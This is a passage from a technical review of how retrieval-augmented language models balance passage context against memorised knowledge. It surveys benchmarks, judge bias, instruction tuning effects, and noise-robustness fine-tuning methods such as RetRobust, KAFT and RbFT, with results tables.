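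Tests like ConFiQA can still show whether noise-robustness training has changed how much a model relies on context. If the model follows false passages as often as before, the training probably hasn't made it less likely to follow passages in general. If it follows fewer, the training may have worked as intended, and only a test with correct passages can show whether the model now rejects those too.

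### True updates and real errors

A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong, paired with real evidence for the right answer. Events after a model's training cutoff are a good source, because the model can't have learned about them and testers don't have to invent anything.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) built such a set from 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026. For each question, they generated a true passage, a false one and one without the answer, all in the same news style. They also asked each model every question without a passage. In the prompt for the results below, they allowed models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give whichever answer they believed when the two conflicted. The last column is calculated from the first two, by the same reasoning as for Qwen3-4B.

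| Model | Right with no passage | Right with true passage | Repeats false passage | Possible acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 86–91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.8% | 86.6% | 94.1% | 86–91% |
| o4-mini | 10.0% | 86.2% | 80.5% | 85–96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% | 82.7% | 93.4% | 82–84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 82–84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71–73% |

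Because the models knew so few answers, ordinary accuracy gives a much tighter estimate of the acceptance rate here than on MIST. The table also shows that a model that repeats few false answers isn't necessarily judging passages well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the fewest, but it gave the passage's answer equally often whether the passage was true or false. It had little basis for telling them apart, because the passages name no sources and a model can't check recent events against its memory.

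Testing only on facts that models can already recall can hide the accuracy they lose when told to distrust passages. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told models to trust their own knowledge when a passage contradicted it. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs, the prompt reduced false answers in all five models tested and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. o4-mini could answer 62% of those questions unaided. On 902 questions about events after its cutoff, the same prompt lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Unfamiliar questions don't always lead to such a drop, though. DeepSeek-V3 could answer only 41% of the older questions unaided, and its accuracy on them with true passages still fell by less than a point.

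Another of their prompts told models to check whether the passage was reliable and to abstain if it wasn't. On the older events, this prompt cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%. Of the 550 correct answers it lost, 536 became abstentions. Abstaining when the passage is correct is a different fault from repeating an outdated answer, and a falling acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

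FutureBench is a limited test of overcorrection. Gemini 3 Flash wrote its passages, so they only approximate retrieved documents. Many questions ask about one-off events, so a model may have no earlier answer to abandon. Accepting a new fact is probably easier than replacing an old one, so testers should report separate acceptance rates for questions the model answers wrongly without the passage and those on which it abstains.

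Dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model knows. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found gaps of months to years between developers' declared cutoffs and the ones it measured, and some models had several partial cutoffs. Some FutureBench questions have recent dates but concern old facts, such as which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Asking each model the questions without a passage catches both problems.

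Three datasets from 2026 come closer to the case of an outdated belief:

- *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collects changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. Its checks admit only direct handovers in which the outgoing person served long enough for models to have learned the name. Adding a news report about each successor would turn these records into a large set of cases like that of Biden and Harris.
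- *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) has 3,511 samples for each of six models. It uses each model's training cutoff to separate stale recall, where the model repeats an answer that used to be true, from invented answers. Testers could use it to select questions on which a model holds an outdated belief.
- *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) covers medical recommendations that later evidence reversed. It pairs up-to-date and outdated documents in the same format, and some of the reversals happened close to or after the models' training. The main experiments test whether old documents override correct answers, but for recent reversals the up-to-date documents could test the opposite.

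### When the grader's memory is outdated

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference answer. This is risky when a passage correctly updates an outdated fact, because the judge may have learned the same outdated fact as the model it is grading. If the reference answer is "Harris" but the judge learned "Biden", it may mark "Harris" wrong. The tested model would then appear to have rejected a correction it accepted.

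*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for this bias by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and telling the judges to grade by the reference. When the replacement was a random entity of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges did worst on answers that matched the wrong reference and should have passed. Failing those answers would make a model look overcorrected. When the replacement matched the judge's own belief, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted their memory.

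Prompting didn't solve the problem. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The choice of judge mattered more, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test. The bias was also weaker for plausible replacements and for questions about fast-changing facts, the cases most like real updates. On FreshQA, which includes such questions, GPT-4o lost 8.4 points with plausible replacements and GPT-5 lost only 0.3. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have weaker beliefs about things that change often.

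The same bias appears without random replacements. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human annotators' grades on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 among the humans. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes." The tested model also answered "yes" but repeated dangerous advice from its passage, such as putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference.

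Scoring short answers with a fixed matching rule keeps the judge's beliefs from affecting the result. MIST's scoring program, for example, compares option letters, numbers and yes-or-no answers directly. But it counts any answer it can't parse as wrong, so training that changes how a model formats its replies can look like a loss of accuracy. A drop in accuracy on the clean and irrelevant versions can reveal this problem, as well as other general damage.

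## Why instruction tuning and factuality tuning also reduce reliance on context

Instruction tuning can make a model rely less on context even if the model never trains on a bad passage. It trains a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) on requests paired with good responses. Factuality tuning, which tries to make a model state what it knows more reliably, can have a similar effect. Neither is designed to teach models to resist bad passages, so experiments on them help show how much overcorrection could come from rewarding a model for using its memory.

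### Context reliance rises, then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how much three base models, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, relied on context during instruction tuning. The ICLR 2025 conference version is subtitled *Why Instruction Finetuning May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance*, and a workshop version from the same conference is subtitled *Why Instruction Finetuning Can Worsen Context Reliance*.

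They used three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models every 50 training steps. One test had 400 questions about invented events. In one of its passages, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat, so a model that follows the context names Herat as the capital. Another test used altered biographies of 500 real people. In a third test, which had no passage, the model had to follow instructions such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the memorized "fonder".

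In every combination they report, context reliance first rose and then fell. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, the rate at which it followed the invented events rose from about 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Across all the conflict tests, its reliance rose from 30% to 60% and fell back to about 35%, so testing only the first and last versions of the model would have missed most of the change.

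Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the decline in context reliance either. The models' average score on four of them kept rising long after context reliance had peaked, even though one of the four was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. SQuAD's passages agree with known facts, so a model can answer from memory without losing points. Context reliance peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

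Goyal and colleagues checked whether reliance on context fell because the models had memorized more facts. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or capitals, and removing them did not stop the fall on questions about capitals. A shortage of examples with context did not explain the fall either. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include context, but when models were trained on those alone, their reliance on context still rose and then fell. The same happened with SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

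Removing examples that the model could answer without their context stopped the fall in reliance. To find them, Goyal and colleagues hid the context, measured the probability the model assigned to each target response, and dropped the quarter with the highest probabilities. Reliance then barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD. A smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain this, since cutting Alpaca down to the examples with context had not helped. However, the model trained on the filtered Alpaca scored lower on the standard benchmarks than the one trained on all of it.

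Context can also become redundant partway through a response. Suppose a user asks for the top five goalscorers from a named country. During training, the model sees the correct start of the response as it learns to predict the rest. Once the first player's name appears, the model can infer the country from it without the context.

### The gradient account

Goyal and colleagues use two kinds of example to explain why training on correct passages can make a model use passages less. If a passage says that Emmy, a person the model has never heard of, loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to answer which instrument Emmy played. If the passage says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory.

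They analyze a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens, a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". In slightly simplified notation, the model scores every possible answer as follows:

$$
z = \sigma_c\,v(c) + \sigma_s\,v(s) + \sigma_r\,v(r)
$$

The vector $v(\cdot)$ holds a token's support for each answer. The weights $\sigma$ are the model's attention to each token. They add up to 1, so more attention to the subject leaves less for the other tokens. Only the context supports the right answer for Emmy, while both the context and the subject support it for Einstein. The subject's support is stronger in Einstein's case because the model learned the fact in pretraining.

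Training lowers the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to the right answer's score is $-(1-p)$, so an example affects the weights less as $p$ rises. For illustration, suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.9 for Emmy and 0.2 for Einstein, so Emmy dominates and the model learns to attend to the context. Later, $p$ might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein, which makes the factors 0.02 and 0.1, so Einstein dominates. Training now raises $p$ for Einstein further by moving the model's attention from the context to the name.

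Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for their small transformer. If at least half of the examples need the context and the learning rate is suitable, the first training step pushes attention toward the context and the second pushes it back toward the subject. The proof keeps the weights that produce $v$ fixed. When those weights can change too, the model also starts to memorize the answers to examples like Emmy's, which then no longer need their context. Adding recall questions with no passage pushes attention further toward the subject.

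This system is much simpler than a real language model. When Goyal and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, its average attention to the context did rise and then fall, but they make no causal claim from that. The filtering experiments are better evidence because changing the training data largely eliminated the fall.

This account differs from the shortcut argument, in which the model learns to ignore context because some passages are false. Here every passage supports the right answer, so a model that always followed the context would make no mistakes in training. Training still increases the model's reliance on memory, because memory makes it slightly more confident in answers it already gets right.

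### What counterfactual data repaired

If the drift comes from examples that agree with the model's memory, adding examples that contradict it should reduce the drift. Goyal and colleagues therefore added passages with swapped names and trained the model to give the false answer stated in the passage. In Alpaca, where the added passages equaled 10% of the original dataset, the model followed the altered biographies considerably more often. It did no better on the phrase-completion test, so the benefit was limited to tasks that resembled the added data. In TULU, where the added passages made up only 1%, the improvement was minimal and reliance on context kept falling.

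Adding the larger number of examples also cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues attribute this drop to the added examples discouraging answers that agree with known facts, which are the answers SQuAD's passages support. The model may have learned to avoid what it remembered, just as Llama-3.2-3B, after preference training on misleading text alone, seemed to avoid whatever the added text suggested.

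They also tried updating only the weights that control attention, to limit how many new facts the model could memorize. This helped on the test with invented events but not on the other two, and it could lower scores on the standard benchmarks.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites this work as a reason to add ConFiQA, which contains false passages, to the training data for a RAG model. That should make the model use context more, but could also teach it to accept falsehoods. Training for context use can also damage other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on context made it more faithful to the context but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Scores also fell considerably among responses of similar length, so shorter responses did not fully explain the loss.

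### Less attention to text marked as the user's

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in a text, even when the text doesn't contradict anything the model remembers. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (2024, later at NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Bai and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight models from five families, comparing each base model with its developer's instruction-tuned version. They hid one sentence in a long irrelevant text, asked about it, and measured the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer.

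Most models recalled fewer keywords after tuning, largely because of the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. Without the template, errors fell and some tuned models did better than their base versions. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The model had therefore kept most of its ability to find the sentence containing the keywords, but the markers made it less likely to use that ability.

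Wang and colleagues trace this to training conversations in which the response depends little on the user's text. They argue that a model learns from these conversations to give less weight to anything marked as the user's. They examined one attention head in each model, chosen for its strong focus on the user's text. When they applied the template, that head's attention to the text fell in every model. Manually increasing attention to the user's text raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. That figure may be optimistic, because they chose the strength of the adjustment on the same test. The adjustment slightly lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic.

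To fix this, they mark the training examples that do depend on the user's text. They first fine-tune a small model on ordinary conversations and measure how much of its attention goes to the user's text as it processes each response. If this attention score is above 0.6, they add an indicator token to the request. Only 10% to 23% of requests in their three datasets qualified. After training, a user can add the same token to a request so that the model focuses on the supplied text.

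With the token, SQuAD scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Recall of the hidden sentence rose much more in some cases, such as from 33.8% to 70.1% for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. But that model's score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general response quality scored out of 10, fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Two other combinations also lost some quality, and the rest improved slightly.

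A RAG developer could add the token to every request that includes passages. The token would make the model read the passages closely, but it wouldn't indicate whether they are true. The experiments also don't show whether the token would help a model accept a correction, because the hidden sentences contradict nothing in the model's memory.

### Factuality methods favor the remembered answer

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested methods meant to make models more truthful. Most of these methods do not change the model's weights. DoLa and ICD change how the model chooses each word by comparing its predictions with less reliable ones, which come from the model's own earlier layers in DoLa and from a second model trained to hallucinate in ICD. ITI and TruthX shift the model's internal activations in directions associated with truthful answers.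 RECITE has the model write out relevant facts from memory before it answers.

The other three methods do involve training. Conf-Num and Conf-Verb use supervised fine-tuning to make a model decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. Self-Eval uses DPO on answers that the model has checked against its own knowledge.

Bi and colleagues measured faithfulness to context with MQuAKE, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They put altered facts in the prompt and counted how often the model's final answer followed from them. In one example, the altered facts are that Stan Lee created the wrestling show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the US is German. The model has to name the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen, and the expected answer is German.

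The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat after ten worked examples, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | What it changes | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | Choice of words | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| ICD | Choice of words | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| ITI | Activations | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | Activations | 32.7% | 26.5% |
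| RECITE | Prompt | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Conf-Num | Weights, by SFT | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| Conf-Verb | Weights, by SFT | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Self-Eval | Weights, by DPO | 57.8% | 59.3% |

The abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%, but the largest in the results tables is 67.9% of the original accuracy. TruthX's accuracy in the right-hand column fell from 82.5% to 26.5%, or 56 percentage points. Some of the other declines in the paper are in points and some are relative, so the raw accuracies are easier to compare.

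The accuracy tables cover only questions with altered facts, so they can't show how much of this drop is a loss of faithfulness to the context. The altered facts are all false, so a method that makes a model more truthful should make it less willing to call German the official language of the US. TruthX raised the model's score on a truthfulness test the most, from 37.6% to 54.2%, and also lowered its accuracy on altered facts the most. Some of the lost answers may also reflect general damage to the model. Bi and colleagues describe outputs that failed because they ignored the required format, and models trained to decline may have declined to answer.

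The models' word probabilities are stronger evidence of a shift toward memory. Bi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words that distinguish the new answer from the remembered one, such as "Kingdom" and "States" when the two answers are "United Kingdom" and "United States". With every method they tested this way, the new answer became less probable and the remembered one more probable. With TruthX, the remembered answer was, on average, more probable than the new one. They did not run this analysis on the three trained methods, whose losses are the most relevant to noise-robustness training.

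### Short claims and detailed ones

Whether instruction tuning makes a model reject false context depends heavily on how the context presents its claim. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same false claims in two forms. The short form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The detailed form added supporting claims, such as that the NBA had drafted Messi. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

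| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Detailed claim, base | Detailed claim, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning reduced how often models accepted false claims in their context by 41 to 50 points when the claims were short, but tuned and untuned models differed by at most 12 points when the claims were detailed. Pandere and colleagues argue that rejecting a bare, unsupported falsehood and relying on memory instead is good calibration, so the lower rate does not mean that the tuned models ignore true context.

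This is a fair reading of the short claims, but the test can't confirm it because it contains no true claims that contradict the models' memory. To a model that learned that Biden was the nominee, a one-sentence report that Harris is the nominee would look much like the sentence about Messi. Pandere and colleagues warn that such models may reject true updates if these are short, and suggest supplying more detailed evidence. The results for detailed claims also fit poorly with good calibration, since the tuned models accepted at least 88% of those falsehoods even though the supporting claims were false too.

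The models may have accepted the longer passages for reasons besides their detail. The longer passages repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, while the short form ended with an unfinished sentence. Pandere and colleagues also didn't use a chat template, which Wang and colleagues had found to change how tuned models use context. A deployed assistant might therefore respond differently to both forms.

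To find out what tuning changes inside the models, Pandere and colleagues estimated how strongly each attention head pushes a model toward the context's answer or the remembered one. For short claims, the base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most influential heads, and only two or three heads per model family switched between favoring context and favoring memory. The connections between components changed more, especially in Qwen, but not enough to count as new wiring by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. They conclude that tuning mostly adjusts the strength of existing heads.

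To test whether these heads cause the behavior, they disabled the five that most favored context. The base models then followed the false claim 31 to 83 points less often, while disabling random heads in the same layers made almost no difference. If noise-robustness training works the same way, a model that overcorrects still has the parts it needs to use a passage, and further training or direct adjustment could strengthen them again. No one has shown this for noise-robustness training, and the study covers only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

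### What carries over to training against noise

The gradient account gives a reason to expect noise-robustness training to overcorrect. Developers often select questions that the model already answers correctly from memory, and Goyal and colleagues had to remove such examples to stop the fall in reliance on context. The account also suggests that adding correct passages to those questions could worsen the overcorrection, since the model can become more confident in its answers by relying more on memory.

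Training on false passages should reduce reliance on context more directly. In the small transformer, attention to a false passage supports a wrong answer, so these examples would reduce attention to the context from the first step, without an initial rise. A dataset with many questions that the model can answer only from the passage should increase reliance on context for longer.

None of the four studies measured an acceptance rate, which limits how well their results apply here. Three used conflicts in which the passage was false, and the fourth used no conflicts, so part of the drop in reliance on context could reflect better judgment about false claims. That can't explain the whole drop, because reliance also fell in the phrase-completion test, where a request to end a phrase with "heavy" makes no claim that a model could reasonably doubt. But following an unusual instruction is a different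 task from accepting evidence that a remembered fact is out of date.

The results also complicate comparisons between a model trained on bad passages and a control copy trained without them. Testing both copies only at the end of training could mislead developers, because bad passages might change when reliance on context peaks, and one copy could be near its peak while the other is well past it. Measuring acceptance rates at several points during training would show whether the copies differ or are only at different stages of the same rise and fall.

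## Supervised fine-tuning on irrelevant, false and correct passages

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of noise-robustness training. A developer pairs questions with good and bad passages and trains the model to give the right answer in every case. If this made models rely less on passages in general, their accuracy with correct passages should fall. Most experiments that measured this accuracy found little or no fall, but they averaged scores over questions the model would answer correctly from memory and questions it would get wrong.

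### RetRobust and what its labels reward

Yoran and colleagues trained an early model of this kind, RetRobust, in 2023. In one of their examples, the question is who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B correctly answers Steve Burton without a passage, but gets the question wrong when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character named Cooper.

RetRobust trains the model to give the correct answer whichever passage comes with the question. This rewards answering from memory when the passage is irrelevant, and rewards reading a useful passage only if the model doesn't already know the answer. The irrelevant passages were real search results rather than edited falsehoods, so training on them did little to teach the model that a passage contradicting its memory is likely to be false.

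To test whether the noisy passages hurt performance, Yoran and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on top-ranked results only. The table compares the two copies on three question sets.

| Question set | Top result, trained on top results only | Top result, trained on the mix | Random passage, trained on top results only | Random passage, trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.3 | 45.7 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
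| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.7 | 66.9 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 69.0 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

The mix improved scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points with random passages. With the top search result, the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Noise in the training data therefore did not measurably lower overall scores in these tests.

A filter that required no training of the main model did far more damage. Yoran and colleagues had a separate model check whether the passage supported the answer, and discarded the passage if it did not. This protected the untuned Llama-2-13B from random passages. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, it cut the score with top search results from 56.0 to 39.9. The score without retrieval was 32.0, so the filter removed about two thirds of the gain from retrieval. They also examined cases where retrieval had helped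 but the filter rated the answer as poorly supported, and found that the passage did support the answer in about half of them.

### Five datasets with up to half the passages distracting

The main evidence against a trade-off comes from Shen and colleagues, who varied the share of distracting passages in the training data. They fine-tuned three Vicuna models (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters) and two Llama 2 chat models (7 and 13 billion) on about 3,000 examples from each of five datasets. In one version of the training data, every question came with a gold passage (one known to contain the answer). In the others, 20% or 50% of the questions came with a distracting passage instead. For each of these questions, they chose the passage among the top ten search results that shared the fewest words with the answer.

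The datasets cover general knowledge (AmbigQA), Amazon products (ePQA), questions that need at least two passages (MuSiQue), school science (SciQ) and conversations (TopiOCQA). The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The table averages this score over the five models after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The last column gives the scores of models that were trained and tested without passages.

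| Dataset | Gold passage, 0% noise in training | Gold passage, 20% noise | Gold passage, 50% noise | Distracting passage, 0% noise | Distracting passage, 50% noise | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 75.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 15.2 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| ePQA | 80.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| SciQ | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
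| TopiOCQA | 68.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 45.0 |

Over all five datasets, the models averaged 70.7 with gold passages whether they were trained with no noise or 50% noise. With distracting passages, adding the noise raised their average from 23.3 to 40.0. Shen and colleagues conclude that using good passages and ignoring bad ones "are not mutually exclusive". Their results also show why developers want noise in the data. Training on gold passages alone cut the models' average on AmbigQA with distracting passages from 36.0 to 15.2, because it taught the models to find an answer in whatever text they were given.

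Although the averages were equal, the score with gold passages was lower after training with 50% noise than after training with none in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. The median change was a loss of about one point. The averages stayed equal because of a few large gains where training on gold passages alone had gone badly. On MuSiQue, for example, training on gold passages alone cut Llama-2-7B's score from 43.6 to 32.7, while the version trained with 50% noise scored 51.4. Shen and colleagues also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the score also fell in 18 of 25 combinations, and the average went from 71.0 to 70.2.

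A loss this small is weak evidence that training made the models ignore correct passages. Each dataset had only 200 test questions, so a single score can be off by about three points by chance. The versions with 50% noise also had half as many gold passages to learn from, which alone could explain a one-point loss. The largest consistent drop was on MuSiQue, where the three Vicuna models lost 1.5, 5.0 and 4.4 points. With 20% noise, none of them lost more than one point.

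Shen and colleagues did not split the gold passages by whether they contradicted the model's memorized answer. But their models answered a far smaller share of questions correctly without a passage than Qwen3-4B did on MIST, so a fall in the acceptance rate would show more clearly in their scores. On MuSiQue, the models scored only 19.0 without a passage. The acceptance rate therefore determines roughly four fifths of the score with gold passages, and a 10-point fall in it would lower that score by about 8 points. On AmbigQA, the same fall would lower the score by about 5 points. The results rule out a collapse in the use of correct passages, but not a loss limited to the facts a model has memorized most strongly.

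ePQA speaks most directly to the worry that models learn to ignore all passages. One of its questions asks how much a product weighs, and the passage is a database record giving 0.34 pounds. A model is unlikely to have such facts in memory. The score of 53.2 without a passage comes largely from guessing, since most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Models trained with 50% noise still scored 79.0 with the gold passage, so they had clearly kept reading the records. But a model has no earlier belief about a product's weight to give up, so ePQA says little about whether models will replace a remembered answer.

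Shen and colleagues may have found so little harm because of how they chose their data. It contained many questions that a model could answer only by using the passages, because they did not restrict training to questions that the models already answered correctly. Their distracting passages were also real search results rather than passages edited to be false.

### KAFT and the effect of mislabeled passages

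An earlier study reached a less reassuring conclusion about the same kind of labels. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT, which they first described in 2022. They wanted a model to follow any passage that answers the question, even against its memory, and to ignore any passage that doesn't. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage, the training targets are

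$$
M'(c + q) =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } c \text{ supports an answer } a \\
M(q) & \text{if } c \text{ is irrelevant or empty}
\end{cases}
$$

In the first line, $a$ is the true answer when the passage is genuine and a false one when the passage is counterfactual. KAFT therefore trains the model to repeat false answers when the passage supports them. In the second line, the target is the original model's own answer, even if it was wrong. The model also has to state whether its answer came from the context or the context was irrelevant.

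Li and colleagues compared KAFT with what they call noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the correct answer, even when the passage is irrelevant. RetRobust and Shen and colleagues' models use the same kind of target. If the passage is irrelevant and the original model doesn't know the answer, then neither the passage nor the weights contain it, so the model can only lower its training loss by memorizing the answer and relying less on the text. KAFT's target for an irrelevant passage is instead the answer the original model would have given anyway.

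The test of context reliance used counterfactual passages about facts that all five original models could recall. The largest model, PaLM 540B, gave the passage's false answer 24 times as often after KAFT as after noisy fine-tuning. The two versions did about equally well with ordinary passages. The KAFT version was also six times as good as the other at not copying an answer from an irrelevant passage.

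Most of the gain in context reliance came from the counterfactual examples, which resemble the test. An experiment without such examples is more relevant to overcorrection. Li and colleagues trained models on data with different amounts of context noise, meaning examples where the passage doesn't support the target answer. Much of the noise came from TriviaQA, whose passages come from a search system and may contain the answer's words without supporting it. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each model followed the false passage.

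| Training data | Estimated noise in the "relevant" TriviaQA passages | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals, loose filter | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals, strict filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals or TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

Both models used the context more when their training data had less noise. But the versions of the data also differed in other ways. The last version left out TriviaQA altogether, and the first also used the correct answer as the target for passages known to be irrelevant. The comparison supports the idea that mislabeled passages teach a model to disregard context, but it doesn't show how much of the difference they cause.

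Better judgment is an unlikely explanation for a lower score on the conflict test. The test contains only false passages, so a model that could detect falsehood could score lower, but the training data for these four versions had no counterfactual passages from which to learn this. Noisy fine-tuning also left the models much more likely than the original models to copy an answer from an irrelevant passage, so it did not teach them to ignore passages altogether. They seem to have rejected the passage mainly when it contradicted a fact they knew well.

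One example in the study is weak evidence of the problem. The question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the altered passage refers to Waters's bandmates in the Rolling Stones. The KAFT model answers "The Rolling Stones", while the noisily fine-tuned model answers "Pink Floyd". The original T5 model also answers "Pink Floyd", so noisy fine-tuning can't have caused that answer.

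Li and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues measured something close to performance with ordinary passages, where the noisily fine-tuned models did about as well as KAFT's. But the noisily fine-tuned models followed far fewer passages that contradicted a well-known fact. Either set of models could have become reluctant to accept a true correction without the average showing it. Neither study tested a correct passage against a firmly held outdated belief, so it is unknown whether this happened in either.

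One drawback of KAFT is that its targets depend on the original model's answers, so a developer has to build a new dataset for each model. Models trained with it also misjudge some passages. In a test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages, the T5 XXL version recognized 98% of the relevant ones but also accepted nearly a fifth of the irrelevant ones (84% precision). The most serious drawback is that KAFT deliberately teaches a model to repeat false passages, which suits a developer who controls the documents better than one who searches the open web. Zhang and colleagues later used KAFT as a baseline for KnowPO.

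### RbFT and training on false passages

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, instead trained models to give the true answer when passages were false. Their method, robust fine-tuning, combines two tasks. In defect detection, the model labels each of five passages as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In utility extraction, it answers the question after 20% to 100% of the original passages have been replaced with bad ones. To create the false passages, they had Llama-3.2-3B generate a wrong answer and rewrite the original passages to support it.

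They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and tested each task separately. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over three question sets, when the models received either the five original search results or false versions of all five.

| Training | Llama, original results | Llama, all false | Qwen, original results | Qwen, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
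| None | 43.8 | 9.0 | 41.8 | 8.9 |
| Answering with bad passages only | 42.7 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 21.6 |
| Detection, and answering with original passages | 49.7 | 22.7 | 45.5 | 16.4 |
| Detection, and answering with bad passages (RbFT) | 48.4 | 33.8 | 45.4 | 25.1 |

RbFT raised accuracy with the original search results by about four points over the untrained models. Training the models only to answer questions when given bad passages lowered this accuracy by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. This is surprising because fine-tuning on question answering normally improves such scores, if only by teaching the model the expected format.

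The last two rows give the best estimate of the effect of training on bad passages, because both versions learned detection and only the passages in the answering task differed. With the original search results, training on bad passages lowered Llama's score by 1.3 points and Qwen's by 0.1. With all-false passages, it raised their scores by 11.1 and 8.7 points. For most developers, the gains would outweigh the losses.

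These scores don't separate questions by whether the model's memory was wrong, but most of the questions again required the passages, since the untrained models answered only 26.5% and 20.8% correctly without them. A model that had stopped using passages would probably have scored far below 48.4% with the original results. The 20,000 training and validation questions were sampled at random rather than chosen from those the models already knew, so training still rewarded using the passages. As with Shen and colleagues' models, training could still have caused a smaller loss on strongly remembered facts.

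Training the model to label defects might help keep it from ignoring correct passages, because it has to identify which passages are wrong instead of discounting them all. But the invented answers usually contradict what the model learned earlier, so it could learn to label any passage that does so as incorrect. Researchers could test this by having the trained model label correct reports of recent events that contradict its older training data.

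### Does fine-tuning have to trade filtering against reading?

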